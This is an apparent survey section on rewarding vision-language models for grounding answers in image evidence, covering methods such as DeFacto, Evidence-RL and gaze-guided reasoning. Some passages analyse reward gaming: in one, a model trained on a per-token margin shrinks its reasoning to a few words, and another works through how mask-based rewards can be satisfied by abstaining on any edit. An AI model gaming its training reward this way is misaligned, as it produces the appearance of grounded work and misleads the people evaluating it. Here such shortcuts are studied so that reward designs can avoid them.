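Human attention maps cover too few questions and too few kinds of image to train a current VLM. VQA-HAT took hundreds of workers to build and contains only everyday photographs, but current models also answer questions about charts, forms and scientific diagrams. Researchers have therefore used software to find the evidence to mask when training these models, and since 2025 some have combined the masks with reinforcement learning.

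### Earlier masks chosen by software

The first software-chosen masks were for models like UpDn. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Answer Questions with Right Image Regions*, considered human attention data too expensive to collect again for every new dataset. Their method, AttReg, compares the nouns in a question and its correct answer with the object detector's box labels. For example, "laptop" matches a box labelled "computer". The closest matches, at most six, are the key objects. AttReg masks the key objects that receive little of the model's attention and, like Teney and colleagues, sets the label of every answer to zero for the masked copy. It found key objects for 80% of the training questions in VQA-CP v2, whereas only about 7% have a human attention map.

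AttReg raised UpDn's accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test from 40.1% to 46.8%, but the whole gain came from yes/no questions. Accuracy on "other" questions fell slightly, from 46.6% to 46.1%. When Liu and colleagues chose their settings on held-out training questions instead of the test split, overall accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. That smaller gain is more convincing because accuracy rose on all three question types and also on in-distribution data. Liu and colleagues also tested random masks, but reported only how many key objects the model's attention ignored, not accuracy. That count fell with AttReg and rose with random masks, so the choice of region affected attention.

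In 2022, Kolling, More and colleagues used the same noun matching in *Efficient Counterfactual Debiasing for Visual Question Answering*, but masked either the objects or the important words of the question. For each masked copy, they removed the five most frequent answers to that type of question from the correct labels. LMH alone scored 53.7% on VQA-CP v2. Adding object masking raised this to 56.1%, adding word masking raised it to 58.3%, and adding both raised it to 59.9%. On ordinary VQA v2, however, the combined method scored 57.4%, below LMH's 61.6%. A weaker language prior would produce this gain on VQA-CP and loss on VQA v2, and masking words helped more than masking the visual evidence.

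### Learning from groups of answers

The newer methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples several answers to the same question and image, and software gives each answer a reward. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

GRPO suits masking because the reward can be any number that software can compute. It needs only a score for each answer, whereas gradient supervision had to differentiate the model's own gradient. But if all the answers in a group earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that group.

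### How DeFacto locates and masks the evidence

Some VLMs crop or zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. *DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer need not depend on those parts, because the model still has the whole image. The method, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the regions it uses and to answer "unknown" when the evidence is missing.

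No person marks the evidence. For each question, the procedure is:

1. A VLM, also from the Qwen2.5-VL family, reads the question and image and lists the things that matter. For "What does his shirt say?" it lists "a man" and "man's shirt".
2. A region proposal network draws candidate boxes around anything that resembles an object, and text-recognition software adds boxes around writing.
3. DINO-X, a detector that can search for any object described in words, scores each box against the listed phrases. Boxes above a threshold are evidence, and all the others are irrelevant.

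Each question then comes with three versions of its image. For the hydrant photograph they would be:

| Image | What the mask covers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | "red" |
| Evidence masked | The hydrant | "unknown" |
| Distractors masked | The fire engine, the car and other irrelevant regions | "red" |

Xu and colleagues built about 100,000 images this way from 16 datasets, including VQA v2, GQA and collections of charts, tables and scanned documents.

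The answer "unknown" replaces the zero labels used in 2020. A VLM can't match those labels because its probabilities for the next word must add up to 1. "Unknown" is also a reasonable answer to "How many hydrants are there?" when a patch covers the only hydrant, as long as the model can detect that something is hidden.

### The reward for each image

The total reward adds three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sel}}$$

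$R_{\text{fmt}}$ is a small reward for following the required format of boxes, a short rationale and an answer. $R_{\text{sel}}$ scores the boxes, rising with their average overlap with the evidence and falling with their overlap with irrelevant regions. Naming no box incurs a penalty. $R_{\text{sel}}$ is always zero on the evidence-masked image.

The answer reward $R_{\text{ans}}$ depends on the image. Let $\text{acc}$ be 1 if the model's answer is correct, $\text{unk}$ be 1 if it is "unknown", and $\text{same}$ be 1 if it matches the correct answer for the intact image, with each 0 otherwise.

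$$\text{intact or distractors masked:}\quad R_{\text{ans}} = \text{acc} - \gamma_{\text{unk}}\,\text{unk}$$

$$\text{evidence masked:}\quad R_{\text{ans}} = \rho\,\text{unk} - \gamma_{\text{guess}}(1-\text{unk}) - \gamma_{\text{corr}}\,\text{same}$$

When the hydrant is hidden, the model is therefore penalised more for answering "red" than "yellow", on the assumption that it can only reach "red" through the language prior or some spurious region. If the detector missed a second red hydrant, this penalty is too harsh because the model used valid evidence.

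The table shows why the distractor-masked image is necessary. It gives the answer reward for four strategies, using the invented values $\rho = 1$, $\gamma_{\text{unk}} = \gamma_{\text{guess}} = 0.5$ and $\gamma_{\text{corr}} = 1$.

| Strategy | Intact | Evidence masked | Distractors masked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "red" | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always answer "unknown" | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
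| Answer "unknown" whenever there is a mask | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer from the hydrant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With only the first two images, a model that abstains whenever any part of the image is masked would earn 2 points, the same as one that uses the hydrant. The models that Ying and colleagues trained with the uncertainty loss alone probably learned that simpler rule. When the distractor-masked image is added, that rule loses 1.5 points.

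It does not rule out every shortcut based on masks. The paper defines the distractor mask as covering every candidate region that isn't evidence, so it will often be much larger than the evidence mask. A model could then get the full reward without using the hydrant, by abstaining when little is hidden and answering when a lot is hidden. Masking an irrelevant region of the same size as the evidence would prevent this. Large boxes also cause a problem here, because a candidate box around the whole street may match the phrase "hydrant" poorly and count as irrelevant. The distractor mask would then hide the hydrant too, while "red" still counts as the right answer.

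*CFCamo* (2026) trains a model to find camouflaged animals and other hidden objects, and it discourages constant abstention differently. It computes one reward for each pair of images, one with the object and one without. Finding the object in the first and abstaining on the second earns 4, and doing the reverse earns −3. Reporting an object in both or abstaining on both earns 0. This removes the incentive to give the same response every time, but the reward alone does not penalise a model that abstains whenever an image looks edited.

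GRPO compares each answer's reward with the mean for its group, and DeFacto samples four answers per image. If a model answers "unknown", "yellow", "yellow" and "red" when the hydrant is hidden, the rewards above are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Their mean is −0.375, so "unknown" is 1.375 above it and becomes more likely. If all four answers are "red", they earn the same answer reward, so that reward doesn't change the model. Xu and colleagues skip the usual supervised stage before reinforcement learning, so their method relies on the model already answering "unknown" some of the time.

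### DeFacto's accuracy and ablations

DeFacto was more accurate than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 15 benchmarks, with a median gain of 10.6 points. The table shows the six on which Xu and colleagues also tested partial versions of the method. OK-VQA requires outside knowledge, VSR tests spatial relations, and DocVQA and TextVQA involve reading text in images.

| Training | VQA v2 | OK-VQA | ScienceQA | VSR | DocVQA | TextVQA |
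|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 54.5 | 85.3 | 2.2 | 84.4 | 71.0 |
| Supervised, intact images only | 61.2 | 42.0 | 82.7 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
| Supervised, with masked images | 66.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 73.0 |
| GRPO, reduced reward | 70.4 | 56.9 | 85.9 | 58.4 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| DeFacto | 79.7 | 68.0 | 88.2 | 70.3 | 85.8 | 73.4 |

Some of the largest gains are weak evidence of better grounding. VSR tests whether a model can tell if a statement about an image is true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time. The untrained model scored 2.2%, almost certainly because its answers were in the wrong format for the scoring. The same may be true of VQA v2, where UpDn, a model from 2017, scores about 64% on the validation questions. Thirteen of the 15 benchmarks also come from datasets that supplied training images, so DeFacto had been trained on similar questions.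 One of the two exceptions is ST-VQA, which covers text in everyday scenes. Accuracy there rose from 64.9% to 74.1%, which is better evidence that the training carries over to new data.

The ablations are also hard to interpret. On DocVQA, supervised training on intact images alone lowered accuracy from the untrained model's 84.4% to 51.9%. Adding masked images to the training brought accuracy to 84.3%, so they prevented the loss but did not improve on the untrained model. On VSR, adding them made accuracy slightly worse.

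The step from the reduced reward to full DeFacto is larger, with gains of 9.3 points on VQA v2, 11.1 on OK-VQA and 11.9 on VSR. The cause is unclear because the paper labels the reduced version as lacking the counterfactual reward but describes it as lacking the reward for choosing regions. The gains could come from naming the right boxes, from abstaining, or from both.

None of these comparisons removes only the distractor-masked images or replaces the detected evidence with random regions throughout training. The accuracy gains therefore don't show whether the location of the masks matters. Shrestha and colleagues raised the same question about HINT and SCR by using random cues.

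Accuracy on intact images also doesn't measure whether a model abstains at the right time. To test this, the ICML version of the paper adds a benchmark, DeFacto-1.5K, which has human-verified evidence regions and measures how often models abstain.

### Measuring an answer's dependence on a region

DeFacto gives the model masked images and rewards it based on its answers. *Evidence-RL* (2026) keeps the answer the model gave to the intact image and measures how much less likely that answer becomes when part of the image is masked. The model never answers questions about masked images, so it has no occasion to learn a special response to masks.

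The method masks a region inside the VLM, after the image encoder has produced the visual tokens. It replaces the region's tokens with the mean of neighbouring tokens outside it, keeping the number and positions of the tokens the same. The researchers argue that zeros would also remove what the hydrant's tokens share with their surroundings, and that this alone could affect the answer. In their tests, masking with mean tokens distinguished regions slightly better (AUC 0.669, where 0.5 is chance) than masking with zeros (0.641) or random noise (0.629).

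Some of the evidence may survive, as with token deletion. The neighbouring tokens may carry traces of the hydrant's colour, and filling the masked region with their mean puts those traces back. The measured dependence could therefore be too low.

For an answer $y$ to question $q$ about image $I$, the fall in log-likelihood after masking region $\Omega$ is

$$s(\Omega) = \log \pi(y \mid I, q) - \log \pi(y \mid I_{\setminus\Omega}, q)$$

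Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and $I_{\setminus\Omega}$ is the image with the region's tokens replaced. The method computes this fall for the evidence region and for three randomly placed control regions of equal area that barely overlap it. The *evidence margin* compares them:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\text{ev}} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the three control falls, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The margin lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if masking the evidence causes a larger fall than masking the control regions does on average.

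Using control regions is a clear improvement over rewarding any reaction to a mask. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, explored a reward equal to the KL divergence between a model's outputs before and after masking the critical region. Alone, that reward would also favor a model that reacts strongly to every mask. In the evidence margin, such a reaction largely cancels out because it also increases the falls from masking the control regions.

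The training reward combines the margin with a score for correctness, $R_{\text{ans}}$:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\; g(m) + 0.10\,m, \qquad g(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.20}\right)$$

The factor $g(m)$ is close to 1 for a clearly positive margin and close to 0 for a clearly negative one, so a correct answer earns its full reward only if it depends on the evidence region.

Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.80, and masking each of the three control regions in turn lowers it to 0.78, 0.76 and 0.72. The log-likelihood falls by 0.025, 0.051 and 0.105, with a mean of 0.061 and a standard deviation of 0.033. The table shows the reward for three possible effects of masking the hydrant, if $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.7 for a correct answer. The last row is for a wrong answer that depends strongly on the hydrant.

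| Answer | Probability with hydrant masked | $s_{\text{ev}}$ | $m$ | $g(m)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.20 | 1.386 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "red" | 0.69 | 0.148 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| "red" | 0.76 | 0.051 | −0.27 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| "yellow" (wrong) | far below its original value | large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The first two rows earn the same reward, although masking the hydrant nearly eliminates "red" in one and barely affects it in the other. The margin measures whether the evidence matters more consistently than the controls, and with only three controls the standard deviation can be very small. The last row shows that a wrong answer that depends on the hydrant can earn more than a right one that does not, although the researchers intend correctness to dominate the reward.

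*Evidence-RL* gives an example from training, a question about the number of wheels on a vehicle. Two responses gave the correct answer, "4", so a reward for correctness alone would not have separated them. One relied on the usual layout of a car, two wheels in front and two behind, and earned a reward of 0.11. The other found one wheel in front, two behind and a spare, and earned 0.78. If both had an answer score of about 0.7, these rewards correspond to margins of about −0.15 and 0.85.

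As written, however, the formula for $s$ gives two responses with the same answer the same margin if the control regions are also the same. The difference presumably comes from the text before the answer in each response.

### Does the margin track the evidence?

To check the signal, the researchers replaced the evidence box with a box around a random object. The average margin across seven task types fell from 0.268 to 0.015. The original box mattered more than a random region 63.6% of the time, while the random object's box did so 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. The positive margin therefore depends on which region is masked.

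The signal is still noisy, since in more than a third of cases the supposed evidence mattered no more than a random region. It is also weaker for questions about whether an object is present, where the evidence region had the larger effect in 55.0% of cases, compared with 63.4% for counting questions. When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, the rate for counting fell to 40.4%, which confirms that the signal depends on the image.

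The position of the box also matters. In a test on 41 counting questions, the margin fell from 0.50 to 0.22 as the box was moved to overlap less with the original. A random region gave a margin of 0.15.

### Evidence-RL's accuracy

The training set contains 15,314 questions about the attributes, number and position of objects in COCO photographs. Training raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine other benchmarks from 61.19% to 67.13%, with gains on all nine. The best other reinforcement-learning method in the comparison averaged 63.99%.

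One of the largest gains was on FREAK, where accuracy rose from 12.2% to 26.4%, though the trained model still gets nearly three quarters of the questions wrong. FREAK's images show things that contradict what people would expect, such as a rickshaw with three tyres or glasses with one arm. A language prior does the most harm on questions like these.

The average rose by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B on the same data for the same number of steps, but rewarded it only for correctness.

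| Benchmark | Untrained | Correctness only | With evidence margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.8 | 89.9 | 93.9 |
| SpatialEval | 52.7 | 40.5 | 54.4 |
| HallusionBench | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| FREAK | 10.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| MathVista | 80.0 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| MMBench | 88.0 | 79.4 | 88.6 |
| MMMU | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| ScienceQA | 90.8 | 82.2 | 93.6 |
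| Average | 62.5 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

The evidence margin adds 12.6 points to the average, and this comparison is much cleaner than DeFacto's ablations, but part of the difference arises because correctness-only training harmed the model. MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions, accounts for 4.4 of the 12.6 points, because correctness-only training cut accuracy there from 66.2% to 36.0%. These questions have little in common with counting objects in photographs, so the difference on MMMU probably has more to do with preserving general ability than with grounding. On VLMsAreBlind, training without the margin produced almost all of the gain over the untrained model.

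The comparison between the trained and untrained models is also hard to interpret. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scores 21 points lower on HallusionBench than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even though it is the newer model. Unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain the lower score, and many kinds of training might fix them.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to evidence, is that the margin made rewards vary within groups. On the questions that depend most on visual detail, correctness-only rewards were identical within 95% of groups, which left GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Adding the margin reduced that share to 3.5%. Any additional score that varies between answers would give the model something to learn from, although it might learn the wrong thing.

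The obvious control is to train a model with random boxes in place of the evidence and compare its accuracy. The random-box test described above only measures the margin, so it does not provide this control. If a model trained on random boxes improved as much, the result would resemble the one for HINT and SCR. Such an outcome seems less likely here because the gains extend to tests that do not reward a weaker language prior, but the published results do not rule it out.

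### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

The researchers also tried measuring the margin over the whole chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The training reward was higher, but the average gain fell from 11.3 to 10.6 points. The model had learned to raise the average margin per token by dropping connecting words, which depend little on the image. Its reasoning on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 when only the answer was scored. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote only "The beds" before answering "2".

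To find the parts of the reasoning that depend on the image, *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks annotated regions and records which words in the response become less predictable. It then rewards correct responses in which attention to the image is stronger at those words than elsewhere. This gives credit to the steps where vision matters, but the reward is based on attention weights, which do not always reflect what a model uses.

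### Declining to answer without a picture

Some ScienceQA questions have a blank square in place of an image. One asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model correctly chose 20 tons. The model trained with the evidence margin responded that it could not determine the answer from the image, and was marked wrong.

*Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behaviour, although no part of the reward refers to abstaining. Whether it is desirable depends on the question. Refusing to guess a hydrant's colour from a blank image is sensible, but anyone who knows roughly what a truck weighs can answer this question without a picture. The effect seems limited to cases where the model expects visual evidence, as average accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks fell by 0.27 points.

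### What object boxes miss

A person sharpening a blurred photograph chooses the regions needed to answer the question, while a detector finds objects that match a description, and the two may differ. For "Which game is being played?", VQA-HAT workers sharpened the player and the racket, but a detector given the question's nouns would search for a "game". DeFacto can do better because a VLM looks at the image before choosing the phrases, but the quality of the mask then depends on how well that VLM identifies what is relevant. Since the model being trained comes from the same family, it may make the same mistakes.

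*Evidence-RL* uses COCO's object boxes, and the researchers acknowledge that whether a box contains the evidence depends on the question. If a question has no suitable box, the method uses one in the centre of the image. This reintroduces the centre bias of the human maps, but here no person has judged that the evidence is in the centre.

Some evidence does not belong to a single object. In one group of VisualFLIP puzzles, Zhu and colleagues leave the objects in place and change the rule that connects them to the answer, such as a sorting rule or a key that assigns symbols to answers. Masking the objects would leave the decisive part of the image visible. A detector also has nothing to mark when the question is about an absent object, such as the missing red bottle.

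A box also covers whatever else lies within its edges. For the question about the man's shirt, DeFacto's phrases include the man himself, so the mask may cover his face, his hands and whatever he is holding. A model trained on that image learns to abstain when the man is missing, which is less specific than learning to rely on the shirt.

Boxes have one advantage over human maps for the removal test. If an image contains two red hydrants, a worker might sharpen only one, but a detector asked for hydrants will usually return both, and masking both makes "unknown" a fair answer. Das and colleagues tested their maps on people, but nobody has done the same with these training boxes.

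## Human gaze as a training signal for current models

Without any training on gaze, current VLMs can predict roughly where people will look. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 to list the points they would examine to decide whether a scene contains a given object, and turned the points into heat maps. In 2,474 scenes containing the object, these maps correlated at 0.73 and 0.70 with maps of where people's eyes rested during the same search. The correlations with maps from people who viewed the scenes freely were 0.15 and 0.16, so a shared preference for the centre of the image can't explain the match. The VQA models of 2016 agreed with people much less, though on a different measure.

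Much of this agreement arises because people look at the object and the models point at it. In scenes without the object, the correlations with human searchers fell to 0.45 and 0.40. The models still partly predicted where people would look for a missing bottle, for example, where GQA's labels have nothing to mark. The order in which the models listed their points barely matched the order in which people looked while searching.

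In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) report a correlation of 0.52 between GPT-4o's predictions and the gaze of ten people over 33 scenes. But they prompted GPT-4o to apply a mild centre bias, which probably accounts for some of the agreement.

If VLMs can already predict this much, recorded gaze may add little to their training. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-VL-8B with and without recorded gaze. The paper uses gaze to shape the written reasoning that the model learns to imitate, and does not mask any part of the image.

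### From eye movements to worked examples

Sarch and colleagues tracked the eyes of 58 people over 7,109 trials: 2,652 counting problems, 2,312 questions about charts and 2,145 visual searches. Participants could zoom in and place markers on things they had already counted or searched. Unlike most VQA-HAT workers, they had to find the answer themselves. The researchers used 6,411 trials for training and held back 698.

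A larger VLM, Qwen3.5-122B, turned the training trials into worked examples. It received the image, the question and, in most conditions, a list of the person's *fixations*, the points where the eyes rested, but not the correct answer. It wrote out its reasoning with coordinates for the evidence, in statements like "the hydrant at (412, 655) is red". The researchers sampled 25 attempts per trial and discarded those with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate the rest. When tested, Qwen3-VL-8B received only the image and the question.

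There were six versions of the training data:

| Condition | What the worked examples contain |
|---|---|
| No gaze | Reasoning written without any fixations |
| Every fixation | A reasoning step for each fixation |
| Shuffled | The same, but with the fixations from a different example |
| Selected fixations | Steps for some of the fixations and no other points |
| Loose guide | Any points the larger VLM finds useful, with the fixations as hints |
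| Raw gaze | The fixations in order, interleaved with what the person said aloud |

Sarch and colleagues call the model trained with the loose guide GGR, for "gaze-guided reasoner". They then trained the models from every condition except the shuffled one with reinforcement learning, using a close relative of GRPO. Answer correctness made up 95% of the reward and correct format the other 5%, with no reward for matching human gaze.

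### How gaze alignment works

To compare a model with people, Sarch and colleagues measure how well the points in its reasoning predict human fixations. They place both on a grid of 1,000×1,000 units. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the model's points and $h_1, \dots, h_N$ the person's fixations. Each model point becomes a Gaussian spot of width $\sigma$, and a thin uniform background fills the rest:

$$q(x) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \mathcal{N}(x;\, p_k, \sigma^2 I) + \epsilon u, \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

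Here $u = 10^{-6}$ is the density of a uniform guess. A score $A$ of 0 means the model's points predict fixations no better than that guess, and each extra bit doubles the typical density at a fixation. The researchers fitted $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ for each condition on 336 of the held-out trials and calculated the scores on the other 362.

Suppose a person looks at the hydrant three times and the fire engine once, with $\sigma = 70$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$. A model that cites only the centre of the hydrant scores 4.31 bits for each fixation there and −1.32 for the fixation on the distant fire engine, an average of 2.90. A model that cites both objects scores 3.34 bits for each fixation, so it does better even if the person glanced at the fire engine only to rule it out. The measure therefore rewards a model for citing the places people look, which may contain no evidence. It does not take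 into account the order or length of the fixations, or the model's internal attention.

Half of a human scanpath predicts the other half at 1.97 bits per fixation. Both halves appear to come from the same person, so this score may be higher than it would be if they came from two different people.

### Every fixation or a loose guide

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over six benchmarks (two each for charts, counting and visual search) and gaze alignment in bits per fixation. The untrained model scored 55.5% and 0.46 bits.

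| Condition | Accuracy, worked examples | Alignment | Accuracy, after reinforcement learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | not tested | not tested |
| Raw gaze | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Selected fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Loose guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

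Explaining every fixation gave the best alignment after the first stage but hardly improved accuracy over the untrained model. Using fixations from the wrong example gave the same accuracy with almost no alignment. The correct human data therefore made no difference to accuracy, as with the random cues of 2020, but here both versions were also more than 8 points less accurate than training without gaze.

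The harm seems to come from the format. People look back at things to refresh their memory, and a VLM that still has the whole image has less need to. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on every fixation re-examined earlier observations 54.8 percentage points more often than the untrained model, and often became confused or got stuck in a loop.

Using gaze as a loose guide avoids this and scores 1.1 points higher than using no gaze. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the larger VLM wrote both sets of examples in a single step. It wrote the examples for selected fixations in three stages, so the restriction on which points it could use may not be the only reason for their lower score. Most of the 9.8-point improvement over the untrained model does not come from gaze, since worked examples without it account for 8.7 points.

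An appendix reports a shuffled control for the loose guide. With fixations from the wrong example, accuracy was 63.4%, 1.9 points lower than with the correct fixations and 0.8 points lower than with none. This is the closest counterpart to the random-cue control for a current VLM, and the correct human data did help. The effect is small, though, and the paper gives no standard error for the shuffled accuracy. Wrong fixations probably lowered accuracy only slightly because the instructions told the larger VLM to rely on the image whenever the two disagreed. Alignment with shuffled hints was 0.68 bits, about the same as with no gaze.

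Nearly all of the gain from using gaze came from visual search, where accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points on counting and fell by 0.5 points on charts. This pattern is plausible, since the main difficulty in visual search is knowing where to look.

The three main gaze conditions ranked in the same order for two other base models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B. Using gaze as a loose guide reached 43.6% and 62.0%, compared with 36.6% and 55.4% for using every fixation. Neither model had a no-gaze version, so these results show which way of using gaze works best but can't show whether using it is better than leaving it out.

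### The same accuracy with better citations

Reinforcement learning removed the difference in accuracy, with the guided and no-gaze models both reaching 68.8%. This second stage used about 117,000 questions, which may have been enough training for the no-gaze model to catch up with what the guided model had learned from 6,411 trials.

Alignment rose in both models, although the reward did not depend on gaze. The no-gaze model went from 0.71 to 0.99 bits, apparently because its points covered more of the image. The share of human fixations close to one of its points rose from 38% to 52%, while the share of its points close to a fixation hardly changed. The guided model reached 1.15 bits and covered 60% of the fixations. It still covered more when the researchers counted only the first ten points from each model (54.8% against 49.6%), so its lead doesn't come only from citing more points.

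To check the citations, Sarch and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge one randomly chosen point, and the claim attached to it, for each of 1,500 questions. The point was on or near the thing described 84.1% of the time for the guided model and 79.8% for the no-gaze model. When they also required the image to support the claim, the rates were 74.9% and 70.5%. Two people judged 100 of the outputs, and each agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol about the point's position on 90 of them. Raters would often agree by chance when most points are correct, and the agreement was only moderate after correcting for this (kappas of 0.53 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect).

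The results separate three abilities that the case for training on human attention tends to run together:

- *Looking where people look.* The models trained on every fixation and on shuffled fixations differ by a full bit here and have the same accuracy.
- *Citing the right evidence.* After reinforcement learning, the guided model is about 4 points better at this than the no-gaze model.
- *Answering correctly.* The same two models tie.

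None of these measures captures visual grounding. A model could write that the hydrant at the right coordinates is red and still have produced "red" from the wording of the question. Sarch and colleagues show a few examples in which the model's internal attention falls near the coordinates it cites, but attention is weak evidence of what the model used to answer. Masking the cited points, and comparing the effect with that of masking random points, would directly test whether the answer depends on them. If the guided model's answers depended more on the points it cites, its reasoning would be easier to check, which could be useful even if its accuracy were the same.

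The two models also reach their answers differently. Compared with the untrained model, the guided model broke problems into steps 18.7 percentage points more often and checked its results 6.6 points less often. The no-gaze model checked its results 25.7 points more often and broke problems into steps slightly less often.

Sarch and colleagues cite *Matched Outcomes, Divergent Gaze* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of visual search in people and VLMs, for the general point that similar performance can hide different strategies. In another example, *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), the VLMs tested had picked up many of the principles that govern human visual search but differed from people on one task, finding a yellow square among yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles. People could narrow this search to fewer items and found it easier than a comparable one, while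 the models made more errors on it than on any other search for a combination of features. The study did not include reasoning models, which may do better.

### Gaze when the question is asked

A system can also use gaze without training the model, by recording where the person asking the question looks. GazeVLM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, crops the photograph to the region the person was looking at and gives the VLM only the crop. This is in effect a keep test in which the kept region is chosen by gaze.

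The method smooths the gaze into a heat map and selects the highest-valued pixels until they contain a share $\rho$ of the total. It then crops the image to the smallest box that contains them. With $\rho = 0.5$, the crop uses about 16% of the visual tokens, yet accuracy goes up.

| Model | Full photograph | Crop | Crop and a small copy of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.5 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
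| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.6 | 78.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.8 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

Adding a low-resolution copy of the whole photograph changes accuracy by less than a percentage point, so these questions rarely need the wider scene. But a very tight crop ($\rho = 0.05$) loses the evidence, and accuracy falls to between 44% and 47%.

Wang and colleagues also compared the gaze crop with four other inputs that used the same number of visual tokens per photograph: a random crop, a central crop, a crop chosen by a saliency model, and the whole photograph at lower resolution. The gaze crop gave the highest accuracy for all three models. The saliency crop did better than the random and central crops but worse than the low-resolution photograph, which scored 8.5 to 15.3 points below the gaze crop. The choice of region therefore matters a great deal here, and neither centre bias nor general visual prominence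 explains the gaze crop's advantage.

A wearable tracker recorded participants' gaze as they asked questions aloud while looking at scenes such as shops, museums and parks, 268 photographs in all. For each question, the researchers kept only about one second of gaze, from when the participant was looking at the relevant evidence. This selection makes the crop likely to contain the evidence, much as an annotator's box would. Unselected gaze would include more searching and might give worse results.

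Wang and colleagues' second test set, VOILA-COCO, has no recorded gaze. *Voila-a*, the paper that introduced it, imitated gaze with mouse traces from people describing images. Cropping also raised GPT-4o's rating of the answers on this set, from 3.98 to 4.45 for the 3B model and from 5.73 to 5.84 for the 7B model.

It is less obvious why a crop should beat the full photograph. The crop may remove distracting objects, and it may also show which object the question refers to. For example, the dataset includes the question "What is the material of the stool legs?", which is hard to answer for a room with several different stools unless the model can tell which one the person means. Extra detail is an unlikely reason, because the full photograph's 15,550 tokens correspond to one for every 28×28 pixels of the original 4,032×3,024.

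*IRIS* (2026) measured the effect of gaze on 500 image–question pairs, using eye tracking while people asked their questions aloud. Gaze raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 35.2% to 77.2% and left it about the same on unambiguous ones. The most informative fixations were those closest to when the person began to speak. Better perception alone could not close a gap like this, because the image does not contain the missing information. If a street has a red hydrant and a yellow one, only the person asking about "the hydrant" knows which one they mean.
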